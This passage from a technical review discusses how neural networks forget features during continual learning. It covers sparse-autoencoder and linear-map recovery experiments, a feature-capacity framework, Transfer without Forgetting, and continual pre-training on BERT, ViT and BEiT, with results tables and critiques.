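Probes for whole classes can miss finer changes. Filus and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary described in the previous section. Their method deals directly with the problem that a dictionary made for an old network may no longer fit the new one:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the first task, then train a dictionary on its representations of the first task's images. The dictionary stays fixed from then on.
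2. Train the network on the next task.
3. Run the first task's images through the new network, and fit a linear map that turns the new representations back into the old ones.
4. Apply the dictionary to the old representations, the new ones and the mapped ones, and compare the active features.
5. For each feature that is still missing, train a linear classifier on the new representations to predict which images used to activate it.

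The map is the matrix *W* and offset *b* that minimise the average of

$$\lVert W\,h_{\text{new}}(x)+b-h_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

over the first task's training images. In the earlier example with four points in a plane, such a map would undo the 90-degree rotation and the tenfold stretch exactly. If fine-tuning had erased the second coordinate, no map could bring it back.

A feature counts as active if its score exceeds its own average on at least 5% of the first task's images. Filus and colleagues distinguish five outcomes:

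| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Retained | Still active in the new representations |
| Seemingly deleted | No longer active in the new representations |
| Recovered | Seemingly deleted, but active again after the map |
| Decodable | Inactive even after the map, but a classifier can predict it from the new representations |
| Lost | Neither the map nor the classifier can find it |

The experiment compared plain training with three methods meant to reduce forgetting: LwF; EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task; and DER++, which stores some old images and keeps training on them. The table shows accuracy when the two tasks were the two halves of CIFAR-10.

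| Method | First task, just after learning it | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |

Plain training and EWC seemed to delete the largest share of features. The linear map recovered many of them, and it worked especially well on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, where almost no features were missing after LwF training. The map also restored most of the accuracy of a class probe fitted to the old representations, but restored it fully only for LwF. The other methods had therefore probably lost some information or changed it in a way that no linear map could undo. A three-layer nonlinear map did no better, which is some evidence that the information was lost.

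Filus and colleagues then divided Tiny ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes. The more tasks the network learned after a given one, the more of that task's features went missing. The share that the map could recover declined slightly under plain training, EWC and DER++, but stayed nearly constant under LwF. The classifiers for missing features also got steadily worse under plain training and DER++. A network trained on ten tasks has therefore lost more than its first fine-tuning would suggest.

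No feature in any of these experiments met the definition of "lost", but the definition makes that almost certain. A feature counts as lost only if the classifier's F1 score is exactly zero, which means that it never correctly picks out a single image. Suppose a feature was active on 100 of 1,000 images, and a classifier flipped a coin for each one. It would flag about 500 images, about 50 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.17. The feature would count as decodable even though the classifier had extracted nothing. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low F1 may mean only marginal recoverability. Two of the decodable features they describe had F1 scores of 0.44 and 0.28. Their balanced accuracy was 0.88 and 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the classifiers did recover information in those cases, but only part of it.

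The linear map also needs a control. A map from the representations of a network trained only on the second task would presumably recover some of the first task's features too, and Filus and colleagues don't report how many. Fitting the map requires the old network's representations as a target, so "recoverable" here means that someone who had saved the old network could find the information again. This doesn't make the information available to the new network's own head.

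### How features fade, rotate and crowd each other

Masip and colleagues propose an explanation for why some losses can be repaired and others can't. They treat each feature as a vector. When training rotates that vector or changes its length, it can do two kinds of harm.

The first is a loss of capacity, meaning that the feature becomes harder to separate from others. The capacity of feature *i* is

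$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i^{\top}\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i^{\top}\phi_j)^2}$$

where φ is a feature's vector and the sum runs over all the features in the layer, including *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6 each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or 0.74. If one of them then fades to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.41 and the other's rises to 0.92. No later layer can undo a loss of capacity, because the overlapping features have already mixed.

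The other harm is readout misalignment. If both vectors rotate together, their capacities don't change, but the old head fails, as in the four-point example. A new head fixes this completely.

To find out when each kind of harm occurs, Masip and colleagues analysed a simple model in which gradient descent adjusts the feature vectors directly. One training step on a new task changes feature *i* by

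$$\Delta\phi_i=-\eta\Big(\sum_j\gamma_j S_{ij}-\beta_i\Big)w$$

Here *w* is the new task's readout vector, η is the learning rate, and γ is how strongly the readout currently responds to feature *j*. *S* is the average product of the activities of features *i* and *j*, and β measures how well feature *i* predicts the new labels. If a feature never appears in the new data, both *S* and β are zero and the feature does not change. If it appears often but does not predict the new labels, training changes it, and nothing in the new task preserves it.

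They tested this by encoding 80 artificial features in 20 numbers and training on five tasks in turn. Tasks that shared no features caused almost no forgetting. When tasks shared all their features, performance on old tasks fell by 36% if a feature's role in one task was unrelated to its role in the next, 33% if the roles were opposite, and 21% if they were identical. When the roles were identical, a new probe lost almost no performance. Repeated use had made the feature vectors over 40% longer, so the old readouts, fitted to shorter vectors, gave the wrong values.

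The prediction that unrelated tasks do little harm doesn't fit the CLIP results well, since training on house numbers damaged recognition of unrelated images more than training on any other task did. In the simple model each feature has its own adjustable vector, but in a real network the same weights produce many features, so training can alter a feature that never appears in the new images. When Masip and colleagues added layers to their model, even tasks with no features in common caused some forgetting.

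Masip and colleagues also tried the framework on a small vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. They used a crosscoder to follow the five most important features of each task through all five stages of training. The features' overlap didn't increase much, but their vectors got shorter after an initial rise in length. To check whether misalignment could explain the falling accuracy, they built a new head for each task from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task, dogs against lorries, probably because the next task, cats against cars, used similar features. It helped the other tasks only marginally. They conclude that fading caused most of the forgetting.

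This result is more pessimistic than that of Filus and colleagues, but the repair was also weaker. A linear map can combine all the numbers in a representation to best fit the old data. The rebuilt head followed a fixed rule, and when features overlap, a feature's own direction is usually not the best one for reading it. Some overlap was unavoidable because the crosscoder had 192 features for a representation of 128 numbers. A new probe on the same transformer would have been a fairer test of whether the information was gone. The transformer was also trained on five very narrow tasks, which probably did more harm than one additional task with five classes.

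Two further findings suggest the conclusion depends on the setting. In layers nearer the input, the tracked features gained capacity as new tasks arrived, much as the early-block probes on CIFAR-10 improved slightly. When the transformer had one shared head for all ten classes, the vectors shrank less and overlap increased more. Masip and colleagues describe the case study as preliminary.

### When the first task is pre-training

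In the Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments above, the networks learned the old knowledge from earlier tasks in the sequence. In *Transfer without Forgetting*, Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to a backbone's pre-trained knowledge as it is trained on later tasks. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, then trained it on CIFAR-100 in ten steps. At each step they also replayed some stored images from earlier steps, which protects what the network learned from earlier CIFAR-100 tasks but not what it learned from Tiny ImageNet.

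By CKA, most layers stayed fairly close to their pre-trained state, and the last residual layer changed the most. To test how much pre-trained knowledge remained, Tiny ImageNet images were classified by the labels of their nearest neighbours in the network's representations. Accuracy fell steadily from task to task. Stretching the representations can lower this accuracy, as it lowers CKA, so a linear probe might have shown a smaller loss. Even so, the steady decline means the tenth task starts from a worse version of the pre-trained features than the first.

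Their remedy keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained network and penalises the working network when its internal representations drift from the copy's. A small trained module selects which parts of each representation to hold in place. The penalty resembles the one that Mukhoti and colleagues used on CLIP. With neither the penalty nor stored images, the network scored under 10% after ten tasks when it had to choose among all 100 classes. Much of that failure came from a bias towards the latest classes, since it scored 73.5% when the choice was narrowed to the right ten. With the penalty but still no stored images, it scored 49.7% among all 100 classes.

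Boschini and colleagues argue that later tasks benefit from pre-trained features if the network can keep them. Part of the benefit may come just from limiting how much the network changes. When they pre-trained on images of house numbers, which have little in common with CIFAR-100, their full method with 2,000 stored images still beat the next-best method by 3.9 points, compared with 6.4 points after pre-training on Tiny ImageNet.

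### Further training with and without labels

The kind of training a network receives later may matter more than its design. In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022) continued pre-training several networks on new data in five stages, using each network's original objective. They then fine-tuned each network on a control task unrelated to the new data to check whether the continued pre-training had made it a worse starting point.

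In the language experiments, BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in hidden words in scientific abstracts. The control tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets and matching questions with answers. After five stages of training, accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point on both tasks for both models.

For images, the new data were photographs of plants and animals, and the control task was to classify household objects from the CORe50 dataset. ResNet-101 and a vision transformer (ViT) continued training on labels. BEiT, a transformer of similar design, continued training by predicting hidden image patches, much as BERT predicts hidden words. The table shows accuracy on CORe50 before and after the five stages, first with the whole network trained on it and then with only a linear classifier trained on it.

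| Network | Further training | Whole network, before | Whole network, after | Linear classifier, before | Linear classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Labels | 94.72% | 74.35% | 82.50% | 22.01% |
| ViT | Labels | 90.56% | 77.42% | 91.90% | 48.25% |
| BEiT | Hidden patches | 90.15% | 86.46% | 52.75% | 52.51% |

The networks trained on labels lost much more, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. Fine-tuning the whole network hides part of the damage, because the network can relearn what it has lost. After a single pass over the control data, ResNet-101 reached 57.6%, down from 94.3% before the five stages.

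Cossu and colleagues conclude that training without labels protects a network from forgetting. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* provides similar evidence. A network that learned CIFAR-100 without labels lost some accuracy on the first task when the second began, then hardly any over the remaining eight. This is probably because predicting a hidden patch or word, like reconstructing an image, requires details that a classifier can ignore.

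However, the image experiment didn't test whether BEiT had learned anything useful from the plants and animals, so it may have forgotten little because it learned little. Cossu and colleagues did check this for the language models, and found a small improvement in classifying abstracts. BEiT also had less to lose on the linear test, where it started 39 points below ViT and finished only 4 points above it. The language models lost slightly more on that test than after full fine-tuning. BERT's accuracy on matching questions with answers fell from 77.9% to 73.4%, a loss of about a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

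Each network also kept its original training objective, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pre-training and later training. Mukhoti and colleagues' results suggest that the later training matters more. Their masked autoencoders, like BEiT, had learned without labels, yet they forgot more than CLIP when fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels.
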